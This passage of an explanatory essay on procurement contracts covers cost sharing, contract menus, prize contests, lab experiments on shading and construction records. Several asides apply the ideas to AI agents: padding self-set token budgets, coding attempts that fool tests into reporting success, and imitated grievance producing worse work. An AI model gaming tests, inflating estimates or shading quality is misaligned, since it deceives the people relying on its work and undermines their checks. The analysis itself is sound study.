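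These habits make it hard to judge contract types by their overruns. In the 1960s, US Defense Secretary Robert McNamara said each dollar moved from cost-plus to incentive and fixed-price contracts saved at least 10 cents. Cross listed eight reasons why a higher share rate might go with smaller overruns, and only one was that the supplier worked more efficiently. For Air Force contracts over $1 million closed between 1959 and 1964, Cross estimated savings of at most 3.5 percent of target cost, after counting the higher profits that suppliers demanded. For 1964 alone, the estimate was a loss of 5 percent. The data were poor, and the expected link between share rates and overruns appeared only after Cross dropped one extreme contract.

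GAO found no link between the share rate and whether the final price met the target in the 62 contracts it studied. The sample was small, and buyers choose share rates partly by how risky a job is, so neither study can rule out that sharing improves efficiency. Both give good reason to distrust a supplier's record of beating targets it helped set.

The same problem could arise with AI agents. If an agent proposes its own token budget and its training reward rises with the amount left unspent, training will favour high estimates as well as using fewer tokens. Checking the estimate against an independent forecast would help, as it would with a human supplier.

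### Choosing a share rate when suppliers bid

McAfee and McMillan (1986), in *Bidding for Contracts*, model a government that takes sealed bids and cannot observe how hard the winner works to limit costs. They find that the best contract with payment linear in cost is never cost-plus, may be fixed-price, and usually shares costs. The share rate must balance the incentive to limit costs against risk sharing and stronger competition among the bidders.

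A small example shows why cost sharing strengthens the bidding. Two risk-neutral firms compete for a job that would cost firm A 90 and firm B 100 before any effort to reduce costs. The buyer reimburses a fraction 1 − s of the winner's cost, so the winner bears the fraction s, and the firms undercut each other on the lump sum they want on top. Either firm can cut its cost by x with effort worth x²/40, so it would choose to cut by 20s.

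Under a fixed price, each firm cuts its cost by 20 at an effort cost of 10. B cannot bid below 90 without a loss, so A wins at 90 and makes a profit of 10. If the buyer and the firm split costs equally, each firm cuts its cost by 10 at an effort cost of 2.5. B needs a lump sum of 47.5, so A wins at that figure. The buyer also reimburses half of A's cost of 80, for a total of 87.5. A's profit falls to 5 because only half of its cost advantage now affects the bids. Under cost-plus, both firms would accept the same fee, so the bids contain no information about cost, and the buyer picks at random and pays 95 on average.

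For any share rate above zero, the buyer pays 90 − 10s + 10s², which is lowest at s = 0.5. If the two firms had the same costs, A would have no cost advantage to profit from, and a fixed price would be best. A buyer with many similar bidders therefore has a reason to prefer a fixed price, at least where the risk is small.

McAfee and McMillan (1987), in *Competition for Agency Contracts*, find that more able suppliers should get larger shares of what they produce. Laffont and Tirole, in *Auctioning Incentive Contracts*, find that the winner of a well-designed auction should get a linear incentive contract.

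Many buyers still choose a plain fixed-price or plain cost-plus contract. Bajari and Tadelis's model in *Incentive versus Transaction Costs* identifies conditions in which one of these is better than an incentive contract. Cost sharing also requires the buyer to audit the accounts, as under cost-plus, and both sides to agree on a new target whenever the plans change, much as they would renegotiate a fixed price.

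### Letting the supplier choose from a menu

A buyer with only one possible supplier can't use competing bids to find out whether that supplier's costs are low or high. Jean-Jacques Laffont and Jean Tirole studied this problem for regulated monopolies in 1986. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2014), explaining Tirole's Nobel prize, describes their solution as a menu of contracts that makes up for what the regulator doesn't know. In the simplest version, described in Oxera's *Menu regulation* (2018), the regulator offers a fixed price that only a low-cost firm would want and a cost-based contract that suits a high-cost firm.

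Take the same two kinds of firm, with costs of 90 and 100, and suppose the buyer faces one of them and thinks both equally likely. A single fixed price has to be 90, or a high-cost firm would refuse. The buyer could instead offer this choice:

- a fixed price of 85
- a target cost of 90, a fee of 2.5 and equal shares

The high-cost firm would lose 5 on the fixed price, so it takes the target-cost contract. It brings its cost down to 90, and its payment just covers that cost and its effort. The low-cost firm would make 5 on either contract, so a few cents more on the fixed price would lead it to choose that one. The buyer pays the low-cost firm 85 and the high-cost firm 92.5, an average of 88.75, and learns from the firm's choice which kind it hired.

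The low-cost firm still earns a profit of 5 from its private knowledge, and the high-cost firm makes only half of the cost cuts worth making. The buyer could get the other half by raising the high-cost firm's share rate, but this would make the target-cost contract more attractive to the low-cost firm, so the buyer would have to raise the fixed price. Laffont and Tirole (1988) describe this as a trade-off between revealing information and producing efficiently. Repeated dealings, which they also study, complicate the problem because a firm that takes the tough contract today reveals that it could accept a tougher one tomorrow.

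Simple menus can do nearly as well as complicated ones. Chu and Sappington, in *Simple Cost Sharing Contracts*, report William Rogerson's finding that a choice between a fixed price and full cost reimbursement can secure at least three-fourths of the surplus from the best possible contract. In the example, a choice between a fixed price of 80 and full reimbursement would cost the buyer 90 on average, compared with 95 for reimbursement alone. This saves 5, while the better menu saves 6.25. Garrett (2014), in *Robustness of simple menus of contracts in cost-based procurement*, finds that the same pair of contracts minimizes the expected payment in the worst case if the buyer has no idea how much the supplier dislikes cutting costs.

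### Prizes and the number of rivals

Under a prize, the losers bear the cost of their own attempts, so rivals have to ask how much a chance of winning is worth. In economists' standard contest model, n equal rivals compete for a prize V, and each one's chance of winning is its share of everybody's spending. A rival that spends x against a total of y from the others expects to make

V × x/(x + y) − x

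It keeps spending until the next dollar adds only a dollar to its expected winnings, which happens when V × y/(x + y)² = 1. Equal rivals all spend the same amount, so y = (n − 1)x, and each spends

x = V × (n − 1)/n²

Two developers competing for a $10,000 prize spend $2,500 each, and ten spend $900 each. Going from two to ten raises total spending from $5,000 to $9,000 but cuts spending per entry by almost two-thirds. At $80 an hour, $900 covers about 11 hours of work on an import tool that takes 100 hours to build. To get the full $8,000 of work into every entry, the buyer would have to offer a prize of $32,000 with two developers and about $89,000 with ten.

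Whether a buyer should want more rivals depends on how it uses the entries. A buyer that wants many people to look for an idea might value their total effort. A company that will install one import tool and discard the rest cares about the best entry, so it would rather receive one working tool than ten sketches.

Prizes are most useful when the buyer can neither observe the work nor prove to a court how good the result is. *Digging for Golden Carrots* (Taylor, 1995) analyses research tournaments for this situation. Contestants try to find the innovation that the sponsor values most, and the winner gets a prize fixed in advance. No court has to assess the quality of the winning entry, because the sponsor owes the same prize whoever wins.

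Taylor finds that the sponsor should limit the number of contestants, because each researcher's effort falls as that number rises. With more rivals, each researcher is less likely to win by trying again, so it stops sooner. Limiting entry also reduces the sponsor's judging costs. In designing the contest, the sponsor has to balance the chance of a result below the ideal quality against the chance of exceeding it, which wastes effort on improvements worth less than they cost.

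Turning entrants away is riskier when they differ in ability and the sponsor can't tell who is good. Competition may also affect entrants differently depending on their skill. *Performance Responses to Competition across Skill-Levels in Rank Order Tournaments* examines 755 software contests and finds that most contestants did worse as the field grew, but the most skilled did better.

Drugov and Ryvkin (2018), in *Tournament Rewards and Heavy Tails*, find that giving the whole prize to the winner produces the most effort when luck varies only moderately. When extreme luck is common, as in sales of creative products, splitting the prize among several contestants produces more.

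### Choosing the best of n attempts

Best-of-n selection looks like a contest among copies of one AI model. The model attempts the task n times, a grader scores every attempt, and the buyer keeps the highest-scoring one. The copies don't decide how much to spend, so the main problem is that the highest-scoring attempt may not be the best.

Suppose each score is the attempt's true quality plus an error. Both follow a normal distribution, independently, with standard deviations σ_Q and σ_E. The scores then have a standard deviation of √(σ_Q² + σ_E²). The highest of ten draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean. Of any lead in score, the part that is true quality is on average

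σ_Q²/(σ_Q² + σ_E²)

When true quality and grader error have equal spreads, grader error accounts for half of the top-scoring attempt's expected lead over the average. Suppose the average attempt deserves 60 points out of 100, and quality and error each have a standard deviation of 5. The top-scoring attempt of ten gets about 70.9 points on average, but its true quality is only about 65.4. About 5.4 points of its 10.9-point lead are grader error.

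The buyer still gains from the selection, since 65.4 is better than 60, though a perfect grader would have found an attempt worth 67.7. To avoid relying on the inflated winning score, the buyer can have a second grader, with independent errors, score the winner again. If the first grader's errors were twice as spread out as quality, only a fifth of the winner's lead would reflect higher quality.

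If the errors are normally distributed, half of the lead remains real however many attempts the buyer makes. This no longer holds when the errors have heavy tails, meaning that very large errors are much more common than under a normal distribution. For example, a coding agent might occasionally produce a program that makes the tests report success without doing the job. As a simplified case, suppose 1 percent of attempts trigger a fault that gives them a higher score than any attempt without the fault, and that these attempts are of average quality.

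| Attempts | Winner's lead in score, normal errors | Winner's lead in true quality, normal errors | Chance that at least one attempt triggers a fault | Winner's lead in true quality, with faults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.0 | 2.0 | 2% | 2.0 |
| 10 | 10.9 | 5.4 | 10% | 4.9 |
| 100 | 17.7 | 8.9 | 63% | 3.2 |
| 1,000 | 22.9 | 11.5 | almost 100% | 0.0 |

With faults, the benefit peaks between 20 and 30 attempts and then disappears. A program that fools the tests is probably worse than average, and if so, the buyer would end up with a worse result than from a single attempt. Extra attempts are more valuable when quality has heavy tails. If a few attempts are brilliant and the grader's errors are modest, the top scores mostly go to brilliant work.

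The same arithmetic applies when a developer trains a model on its high-scoring attempts, but the grader's errors then affect the model's later work as well as a single delivery.

Copies of a model differ from human rivals in two ways. Ten developers competing for $10,000 might each do 11 hours of work, but a copy of a model works as hard alongside nine others as it would alone, because its instructions and training don't have to change. Taylor's reason for limiting entry therefore doesn't apply. However, the buyer pays for every attempt, and each tenfold increase in attempts adds less quality than the last. In the table, going from 10 attempts to 100 adds about 3.4 points of true quality, even with normal errors.

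The copies also tend to make the same mistakes. If the regional offices write dates as 03/04, a developer might have a 30 percent chance of swapping the day and month. The chance that ten developers working independently would all get it wrong is about 6 in a million. If ten copies of a model always read the date the same way, the chance that all ten are wrong is still 30 percent, and in that case the grader would have no correct version to pick.

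Real copies fall somewhere between these cases. If three-quarters of the variance in quality is common to all the copies, the standard deviation among them falls from 5 to 2.5, and the expected gain from ten attempts drops from 5.4 points to 1.7. Giving the copies different instructions, or using different models, would restore some variety. Neither would help if every attempt lacks the same unstated requirement, such as handling duplicate customers.

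## Experiments with paid human workers

Contract records are a poor test of the economic models because buyers and suppliers choose their contracts. A firm that takes fixed-price work may differ in unrecorded ways from one that bills by the hour. Experimenters can avoid this problem by paying the same people under different rules and comparing their work.

### Factory workers paid for quantity

*Testing the Theory of Multitasking* (Hong, Hossain and colleagues, 2015) reports one such experiment, with 126 workers in five factories in Fujian, China, that make clocks, alarms and GPS devices. The workers did simple jobs such as packing alarm devices or fitting parts into clock modules. The factories counted each worker's output but inspected at most 5 percent of the products and did not record who had made them. Workers therefore risked almost nothing by being careless, so r, the future profit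 a supplier loses by shading, was close to zero.

A session usually lasted three days. After a day on normal pay, a randomly chosen half of the workers received a letter offering a bonus for every unit above an hourly target, and the other half received a letter that only encouraged them to work hard. The next day the two groups swapped. The target was about 24 percent above average output, and the bonuses came to roughly 40 percent of base pay. Inspectors checked every item and noted who had made it. The workers did not know about the inspections or the experiment.

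Compared with the encouraging letter, the bonus raised hourly output by 16.2 percent and the defect rate by 72.4 percent. Output net of defects still rose. The direction of the increase in defects is more reliable than its size. Defects were rare, at 1.2 percent of the possible total after the letter and 1.6 percent under the bonus, an increase of a third. The 72.4 percent figure comes from comparing each worker's hours on a logarithmic scale, where going from no defects to one counts as a very large increase, and about a quarter of the hours had no defects.

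The encouraging letter alone raised output by about 9 percent over the first day, with no significant rise in each worker's defects. The extra defects under the bonus therefore probably came from workers shifting their attention to what it rewarded, as Holmstrom and Milgrom's multitask model predicts, rather than from faster work alone.

The bonus's effect depended on how the factory normally paid. Among workers on a flat hourly wage, the bonus raised output by 29 percent and defects by 97 percent. Among workers on a piece rate, it raised output by 3.7 percent and did not significantly raise defects. A piece rate is a fixed price for a small job, so these workers already had a reason to hurry, and Hong and colleagues suggest they were near the limit of what they could produce. They may also have been cutting quality for years, but the experiment can't show this, because the factories chose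 their own pay systems and made different things.

### When paying by the piece did no harm

Other studies found that paying for quantity does not affect quality. IZA World of Labor's *Multitasking at work* reports evidence of the "you get what you pay for" problem in many settings, but Hong and colleagues describe the earlier findings as mixed and the measured effects as mostly weak. They think the result depends on whether the buyer can see the unpaid part of the work. An earlier experiment by Hossain and List, in one of the same factories, found that a quantity bonus did not reduce quality on jobs where managers could observe it. Windshield installers in a well-known study of piece rates had to redo faulty work at their own expense.

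When the *Journal of Public Economics* paid academic referees to meet a deadline, they sent in their reports much sooner. The quality of their recommendations to the editor, who knew their names, did not change, but their anonymous reports to the papers' authors became slightly shorter.

*Carrots That Look Like Sticks* (Al‐Ubaydli, Andersen and colleagues, 2015) reports experiments in which people on a piece rate did better work than people on a flat wage, although the piece rate rewarded only quantity. The paper's explanation is that workers don't know how closely an employer can monitor them and take a piece rate as a sign that it monitors well. The Fujian workers already knew how closely they were monitored, because they had worked under the factories' light inspections for some time.

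A supplier's behaviour depends on what it believes the acceptance check covers, which may be more than it does cover. A developer who suspects that the company will test how the software handles duplicate customers has a reason to handle them even if no such test exists. The same could be true of an AI agent that cannot see its grader's tests, though it would gradually learn in training which kinds of work never affect its score.

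### Fines, wages and voluntary bonuses

Buyers can also try to get good work by promising to pay for it afterwards. *Fairness and Contract Design* (Fehr, Klein and Schmidt, 2005) compared this with enforceable penalties in an experiment with students in Munich. Half the students in each session were buyers and half workers. Over ten rounds, nobody met the same partner twice or could build a reputation. A worker chose an effort from 1 to 10. Each unit of effort was worth 10 tokens to the buyer, while the worker's cost rose from nothing at an effort of 1 to 4 tokens at 4 and 20 at 10. The students took home real money according to their tokens.

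Buyers could offer three kinds of contract:

- An *incentive contract* paid a wage and set a fine of up to 13 tokens for missing a required effort. The buyer paid 10 tokens for a checking system that caught shirkers a third of the time.
- A *trust contract* paid a wage in advance and asked for a certain effort in return.
- A *bonus contract* paid a wage and promised a bonus for good work, which the buyer was free not to pay.

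The expected fine is at most 4.33 tokens, so an effort of 4 is worthwhile for the worker but an effort of 5, which costs 6 tokens, is not. If everybody were selfish, a buyer would earn 26 tokens from the best incentive contract and 10 from either of the others, because no selfish buyer would pay a voluntary bonus.

When buyers could choose only between incentive and trust contracts, this prediction was roughly right. About 69 percent of offers were incentive contracts, and the share grew with experience. Buyers lost money by offering generous wages, because an extra 10 tokens bought only 0.4 units of effort, worth 4 tokens. But many buyers using incentive contracts demanded more effort than the fine could enforce, and in 62 percent of those contracts the worker did the minimum. Buyers lost 7.6 tokens on average when they demanded too much and earned 8.6 when they demanded only what the fine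 could enforce.

When the bonus contract was available, buyers chose it in 202 of 230 offers and never chose a trust contract. Effort under the bonus contract was generally above 5, and buyers earned 27 tokens on average, about three times as much as from the well-designed incentive contracts. Yet in 21 percent of the cases where the worker did more than the minimum, the buyer paid no bonus.

Fehr and colleagues explain this by assuming that 40 percent of people want to share gains equally and the rest are selfish. A fair-minded buyer would raise the bonus by about 6 tokens for a unit of effort that costs the worker 2. A worker who thinks there is a 40 percent chance of meeting such a buyer expects 2.4 tokens for that unit and does the work. The eighth unit costs 3 tokens but raises the expected bonus by only 2.6, so a selfish worker stops at 7. Selfish buyers therefore also benefit from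 the incentive that fair-minded buyers create.

The result held when the instructions described the two sides as buyers and sellers instead of employers and employees. Sellers' average effort was 4.43 under bonus contracts and 2.16 under incentive contracts. In a related experiment in Fehr and Schmidt's *Fairness and Incentives in a Multitask Principal-Agent Model*, workers had two tasks and the buyer could contract on only one. Almost all workers on a piece rate for that task neglected the other, while workers who hoped for a voluntary bonus put high effort into both.

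Buyers in these experiments could see how good the work was, even when they could not have proved it in court. A bonus is much less useful when the buyer never discovers a flaw, such as an import tool silently merging two customers' records.

### Shading out of grievance

Suppliers may also do poor work because they resent how the buyer has treated them. Hart and Moore, in *Contracts as Reference Points*, propose that a contract shapes what each side feels entitled to. If the contract allows several outcomes and a supplier gets a worse one than it thinks it deserves, it does worse work. A rigid contract with only one price avoids this resentment, but a flexible one lets the two sides adjust when circumstances change.

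Fehr, Hart and Zehnder (2011), in an article also called *Contracts as Reference Points*, tested the theory on 328 students in Zurich. A normal-quality product was worth 140 points to the buyer, and a low-quality one was worth 100. Normal quality cost the seller 20 points with a probability of 80 percent and 80 points otherwise, and low quality cost 5 points more. A selfish seller would therefore never choose low quality, which rules out saving money as the reason for shading.

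Buyers chose between two contracts before anyone knew the cost, and sellers competed for the contracts in an auction. Under a rigid contract, the auction fixed the price, and no trade took place if the cost turned out to be high. Under a flexible contract, the auction set only a minimum price. Once both sides knew the cost, the buyer picked the final price, up to 140. The seller saw this price and then chose the quality.

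When costs were low, sellers delivered normal quality in 94 percent of the rigid contracts and 75 percent of the flexible ones, even though buyers paid more on average under the flexible contracts (51 points, against 41). At the lowest possible price, 35, the estimated share of normal quality was 94 percent under a rigid contract and 60 percent under a flexible one, so quality at the same price depended on what else the contract had allowed. Buyers earned an average of 77.9 points from rigid contracts and 68.9 from flexible ones, but flexible contracts would probably earn them more if high costs were more common.

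Two further versions of the experiment tested this explanation. One lowered the highest price in flexible contracts from 140 to 95, which left only one possible price when costs were high. The other replaced the auction with a random draw from the prices that earlier auctions had produced.

| Version | Normal quality, rigid contract | Normal quality, flexible contract, low cost | Normal quality, flexible contract, high cost |
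|---|---|---|---|
| Auction, prices up to 140 | 94% | 75% | 70% |
| Auction, prices up to 95 | 95% | 81% | 95% |
| Random draw, prices up to 140 | 84% | 78% | 84% |

With the lower ceiling, sellers facing high costs received slightly less money and shaded much less often, as the theory predicts. Without the auction, sellers shaded more under rigid contracts, even though prices were similar. Fehr and colleagues conclude that sellers accept a low fixed price more readily when competition has set it.

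Erlei and Reinhold (2012), in *To Choose or Not to Choose*, repeated the main experiment with students at Clausthal University of Technology and found many more cases of low quality than the original had. In a second version, buyers did not choose the type of contract, and sellers shaded less under both types. They infer that some sellers were punishing buyers for choosing a rigid contract, and that others expected generosity from buyers who had chosen a flexible one. Each version had only 40 students, and they had changed the instructions and the information that buyers received. They still found that the contract affected what sellers felt entitled to, which is consistent with the theory, but the 94 percent figure may not hold elsewhere. Fehr, Hart and Zehnder later found, in *How Do Informal Agreements and Renegotiation Shape Contractual Reference Points?*, that the main effect persisted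 when the parties could make informal agreements and renegotiate.

The Munich and Zurich results seem to conflict, since a voluntary bonus is about as flexible as pay can be, but the two experiments differed in who acted last. In Munich, the buyer decided what to pay after seeing the work, so a worker could earn more by doing well. In Zurich, the buyer set the price first, and the seller could then retaliate.

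### From short tasks to real contracts

These designs differ in how firmly they establish cause and effect. Hong and colleagues randomized the order of the bonus and observed each worker with and without it, so the bonus very likely caused the extra defects. The Munich and Zurich experiments matched participants at random but let buyers choose the contracts. Part of the difference between contracts may therefore reflect what the other side inferred about the buyer from that choice, an effect Erlei and Reinhold found.

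None of the experiments involved work like the import tool. The factory jobs took minutes and needed little training, and "effort" in the laboratory was a number a student typed in. Nobody had to interpret a vague statement of work or deal with a change of plan, so the experiments don't test Bajari and Tadelis's argument that complex projects need flexible contracts. The laboratory researchers also deliberately removed repeat business, which in real contracts gives suppliers a reason not to shade. A software developer may also document code out of professional pride or because colleagues will read it, reasons that don't apply to a student choosing a number. These differences probably make shading look more common than it is among established suppliers, though students also have no shareholders pressing them to cut costs.

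### Which motive could apply to an AI agent

Whether a fixed price reduces shading depends on the supplier's motive. A supplier that shades to save money does it most under a fixed price, but one that shades out of grievance does it least under a fixed price it won in fair competition. Suppose a company tells a developer it will pay "between $8,000 and $12,000, depending on how things go" and then pays $8,000 before the final documentation is due. A resentful developer might write a useless manual even if a good one would take no longer. If the developer had bid a flat $8,000, they would have less to resent, but skipping the manual would still save them several hours.

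The motive of saving money carries over to an AI agent when its training penalizes token use or a tight limit makes tokens scarce. Grievance is harder to carry over, because it requires a supplier that compares what it got with what it might have got and is willing to lose something to punish the buyer. Training by reward has no such step, and the reward arrives after the attempt, too late for the agent to respond by doing worse work.

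A language model could still imitate grievance, because it has learned from text in which badly treated workers do bad work. A customer who mentions a stingy price in the instructions might then get a worse tool. This effect should be distinguishable from shading caused by token penalties in training. Imitated grievance should appear only when the agent has some information about how the buyer is treating it, whereas shading from training should persist even if nobody mentions payment.

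## Project records from construction and infrastructure

Unlike the experiments, contract records cover work that lasts for months, plans that change and suppliers with reputations to protect. A typical file on a building or road project contains the bids, an engineer's estimate of the cost, the promised and actual completion dates, the final payment, and the change orders, which are written amendments to the work and the price. The file seldom shows how good the finished work was. For example, it records a road contract as completed even if the surface wears out in eight years instead of fifteen.

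Makovšek and Bridge (2021), in *Procurement Choices and Infrastructure Costs*, point out that cost overruns are embarrassing and easy to measure, while it is much harder to tell whether a project was expensive for what it delivered. Buyers may therefore favour contracts that do well on the visible measures. Makovšek and Bridge conclude that little is known about how the choice of contract affects results, even in rich countries with competent public buyers.

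### Which buildings went to auction

In *Auctions Versus Negotiations in Procurement*, Bajari and colleagues studied 4,087 private building projects in Northern California between 1995 and 2000. The average project was worth about $9.5 million, and the largest close to $800 million. Private owners could choose a contractor however they liked:

| How the owner chose the contractor | Private projects | Public projects |
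|---|---|---|
| Negotiation with a chosen contractor | 43.3% | 1.0% |
| Bids from invited contractors | 37.2% | 0.2% |
| Bids from contractors that had pre-qualified | 1.1% | 1.8% |
| Open bidding | 18.4% | 97.0% |

The law requires open bidding on most public projects, so only the private column shows what buyers prefer. The data do not record how contractors were paid, but industry literature indicates that most negotiated contracts are cost-plus and nearly all auctioned ones are fixed-price. Bajari and Tadelis's model, in which a fixed price makes changes costly, predicts that owners will negotiate complex projects and auction simple ones.

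The records fit this prediction. Owners were more likely to negotiate when a project had a higher estimated value, more floor space or more kinds of work, such as plumbing and wiring. The effect is moderate. In the largest sample, doubling both the value and the floor area is estimated to raise the odds of negotiation by about a quarter, which would move an average project from a 43 percent chance to about 49 percent.

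Owners also negotiated contracts more often when contractors were busy. The negotiated share rose from 40 percent in 1995–96 to 48 percent in 1999, at the peak of the technology boom, when the average job attracted about one fewer bidder. It fell back to 40 percent in 2000–01. Experienced owners were more likely to hold auctions, perhaps because they found the paperwork easier.

Several explanations besides payment could produce the same pattern. An owner who negotiates can ask the contractor to find mistakes in the drawings before work starts, whereas a bidder in an auction has a reason to keep quiet about them. Bajari and colleagues acknowledge that their results can't separate this advantage from the flexibility of cost-plus. They also measure complexity only by project size. They checked whether big projects had too few capable bidders for an auction, and found that bigger projects attracted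 more bids.

They also considered whether fear of shoddy work leads owners to avoid auctions. They answer that contractors must buy a performance bond, under which an insurer pays up to the full amount of the bid if the contractor fails to build what the plans specify. Insurers have no reason to back a contractor known for cutting corners. This is a good argument about quality that the plans describe, but a bond doesn't protect the owner against poor work that complies with the plans.

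Reputation may matter more. The odds that the chosen contractor had other jobs in the data were roughly six to eleven times as high when the owner negotiated as when the job went to open bidding. Contractors with good reputations have more future business to lose by skimping on the work, so if cost-plus buildings turned out better, the reason could be the contractors rather than the contract.

### What gaps in the plans cost

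Bajari and colleagues summarise engineering studies of construction in which, typically, at least half the projects had changes worth 2 percent or more of the contract price. The most common causes were faulty plans, changes in what the owner wanted, and ground or site conditions that differed from the reports.

Most American highway work uses a *unit-price contract*, which mixes the types described so far. The contractor bids a rate for each item, such as a ton of asphalt, and the buyer pays for the quantities the job turns out to need. The contractor bears the risk that a ton of asphalt costs more than expected, and the buyer bears the risk that the road needs more tons. In a US government sample that Makovšek and Bridge describe, 93 percent of the conventionally procured highway projects used unit prices.

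Under unit prices, a bidder who notices a mistake in the plans can profit from it. Suppose the plans list 1,000 tons of asphalt and 500 cubic yards of digging, but one contractor realises the job will need 1,000 cubic yards of digging.

| | Asphalt rate | Digging rate | Total bid on listed quantities | Payment for actual quantities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight bid | $100 | $20 | $110,000 | $120,000 |
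| Skewed bid | $90 | $40 | $110,000 | $130,000 |

The two bids look equally cheap, but the skewed one brings in an extra $10,000. A contractor that expects this gain can lower its total to win the job, so the buyer may hire the bidder who best understood the flaws in the plans rather than the one with the lowest costs.

In *Bidding for Incomplete Contracts*, Bajari and colleagues found that bidders on highway paving contracts respond strategically to gaps in the contract. They used the bids to estimate adaptation costs, which are the costs of disruption and renegotiation when the work changes, at 7.5 to 14 percent of the winning bid. On a $2 million paving job, that is $150,000 to $280,000. Contractors expect these costs and include them in their bids, so the buyer pays for them even when the bidding is competitive.

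The markups that contractors earn from private information and weak competition were much smaller. For paving, a highway department probably gains more from better plans than from attracting another bidder. Paving is fairly simple, so gaps in the plans may cost more on complicated projects. However, the study compares bids for contracts of one general type and does not show how much a cost-plus contract would have saved.

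### Paying for speed

Highway departments can measure how long a job takes, and delays are expensive for drivers. Bajari and Lewis (2009), in *Procurement Contracting with Time Incentives*, studied more than 1,300 contracts that California's transport department, Caltrans, awarded between 2003 and 2008. Under a standard contract, the lowest bidder wins and must finish by a deadline that the department's engineer sets. The contractor pays damages for each late day but earns nothing for finishing early.

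Caltrans awarded some contracts by "A+B" bidding, in which contractors bid a price (A) and a number of days (B). The department puts a dollar value on each day, and the lowest combined score wins. If a day is worth $10,000, a bid of $5 million and 200 days scores $7 million and loses to a bid of $5.3 million and 150 days, which scores $6.8 million. The winner receives the price it bid and owes damages for every day beyond the number it promised.

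In some of the first A+B contracts, Caltrans charged less for each late day than the scoring credited for each day cut from the schedule. Promising one day fewer therefore improved a contractor's score by more than it would cost in damages, and contractors promised to finish in a single day. Caltrans later made the two amounts equal. A developer could make the same mistake with an AI agent by rewarding it for proposing a small token budget and penalizing it too little for exceeding that budget.

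With the corrected terms, contractors promised to finish in about 60 percent of the time the engineers had allowed, and they nearly always did. *Procurement Contracting With Time Incentives* (2011) reports that they finished 30 to 40 percent faster than on similar standard contracts. Using cautious assumptions about traffic, Bajari and Lewis estimate that the time saved was worth about $6.5 million per contract to drivers. Winning bids were 7 to 11 percent higher, or roughly $1.2 million to $2.1 million on contracts averaging $23 million.

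Caltrans chose large projects on busy roads for A+B bidding. But Bajari and Lewis know the rules it followed and compared each A+B contract with standard ones of similar size and type, so the incentive itself probably caused most of the difference. They estimate that the cost of speeding up rises steeply. Contractors can save the first few days cheaply by removing slack from the schedule, but then need more crews or longer shifts. Using weaker time incentives on many more contracts would therefore do more good than using strong ones on a few.

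In a companion study, *Moral Hazard, Incentive Contracts and Risk*, Lewis and Bajari examined daily records of planned work, hours worked and delays on Minnesota highway projects and found evidence that contractors adjust their effort to the contract. In simulations, a better-designed time incentive would have produced large gains without making contractors' pay much riskier.

### The evidence on finished quality

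Holmstrom and Milgrom's multitask model suggests that contractors who hurry will neglect whatever the department doesn't measure. Bajari and Lewis looked for this in the deductions that Caltrans makes from payments when a contractor finishes late or fails to meet the specifications. Deductions were higher on A+B contracts, but the difference was small relative to the size of the contracts and not statistically significant. They also cite Fick and colleagues (2010), who compared quality deductions on 455 standard contracts and 22 with time incentives in one state and found no significant difference.

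These results are reassuring about quality that inspectors check, because highway engineers test materials at random during construction and a contractor who skimps on asphalt takes a real risk. They are less reassuring about anything else, because deductions cover only faults that somebody noticed. The 22 contracts are also too few to rule out a moderate effect, and the comparison is between contracts with stronger and weaker rewards for speed, not between fixed-price and hourly contracts.

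Other studies count defects or the cost of repairing them. *Influence of Project Type and Procurement Method on Rework Costs* (Love, 2002) used a questionnaire to collect the cost of redoing faulty work on 161 Australian building projects. Contrary to Love's expectation, these costs did not differ by procurement method. *Re-visiting Quality Failure Costs in Construction* (Love, Teo and Morrison) had better data, with 7,082 reports of work that failed to meet requirements, from 218 projects that one contractor delivered between 2006 and 2015. According to a summary by the Get It Right Initiative, the failures cost an average of 0.18 percent of the original contract value, and the cost differed by procurement method and contract size.

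Neither study isolates the effect of payment rules. "Procurement method" usually refers to who designs the building and when the contractor joins the project, which tends to vary with how the contractor is paid. In the US highway sample, for example, most contracts that combined design with construction used lump-sum payment, compared with only 2 percent of conventional ones. A difference between methods could come from any of these features.

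Rework is also an awkward measure of shading, because shading that passes the acceptance check leaves no rework to report. Payment terms may affect what contractors report. A fixed-price contractor pays for its own repairs, so it has a reason to avoid mistakes that an inspector will catch and a reason not to report the others. A cost-plus contractor can record repairs freely because the owner pays for them. Cost-plus projects could therefore have more defect reports and still produce better buildings.

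People in the industry believe that fixed prices harm quality. Bajari and colleagues reproduce the results of a survey of 36 building projects by Ibbs and others, which rated the incentive for quality as weaker under a fixed price than under cost-plus. In New Zealand, *Procuring for quality* (Curtis, Simpson and Kennerley, 2021) gathered views that low-price tendering creates adversarial relationships and puts price ahead of value. These opinions come from people who see the work close up, but they may also reflect a poor relationship with a contractor, and neither source includes measurements of the buildings' quality.

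Research on payment rules often measures time and cost. *Choosing Appropriate Contract Methods for Design-Build Projects*, for example, found less delay and cost overrun under a guaranteed maximum price, where the owner reimburses costs up to a cap, than under a lump sum. Owners who chose contractors for their qualifications also used guaranteed maximum prices more often, so the better results may come from better contractors.

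The evidence that fixed prices cause quality shading in construction is weak. The theory predicts it and practitioners report it, but studies of defects neither confirm it nor rule it out. A convincing test would have inspectors examine comparable buildings several years after completion, without knowing how each contractor was paid.

### How a target-cost contract divides an overrun

Records from target-cost projects are also difficult to interpret. Makovšek and Bridge describe how the buyer adjusts the target for changes and unexpected events during the work, so the final saving or overrun is measured against the adjusted target, not the original.

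The Roman engineer Vitruvius recommended an ancient Greek rule under which the treasury covered overruns up to a quarter of the builder's estimate and the builder paid anything beyond that from his own property. The builder's share rate was therefore 0 up to 125 percent of the estimate and 1 after that.

Many large British projects use Option C of the NEC contract, a family of standard forms for engineering work. The buyer divides the possible final cost into bands, set as percentages of a target, and specifies the contractor's share of any saving or overrun within each band. The contractor's total share is the sum across the bands. For example, on a target of £100 million, the contractor might take half of any saving or overrun between £90 million and £110 million and none outside that range, with a fee of 8 percent of its costs.

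| Final cost including fee | Contractor's share | Buyer pays | Fee, plus or minus the share |
|---|---|---|---|
| £90m | gains £5m | £95m | £11.7m |
| £100m | nothing | £100m | £7.4m |
| £110m | pays £5m | £105m | £3.1m |
| £130m | pays £5m | £125m | £4.6m |

Between £90 million and £110 million, each extra pound of cost leaves the contractor worse off. Above £110 million, the buyer pays all further costs and the fee keeps growing, so the contractor does better with an overrun of £30 million than with one of £10 million. The fee also has to cover some overheads, which reduces the contractor's gain. The contract then becomes cost plus a percentage of cost, which US law forbids federal agencies to use. The buyer could instead make the contractor bear all costs above £110 million, but this would encourage the contractor to cut corners once costs passed that level.

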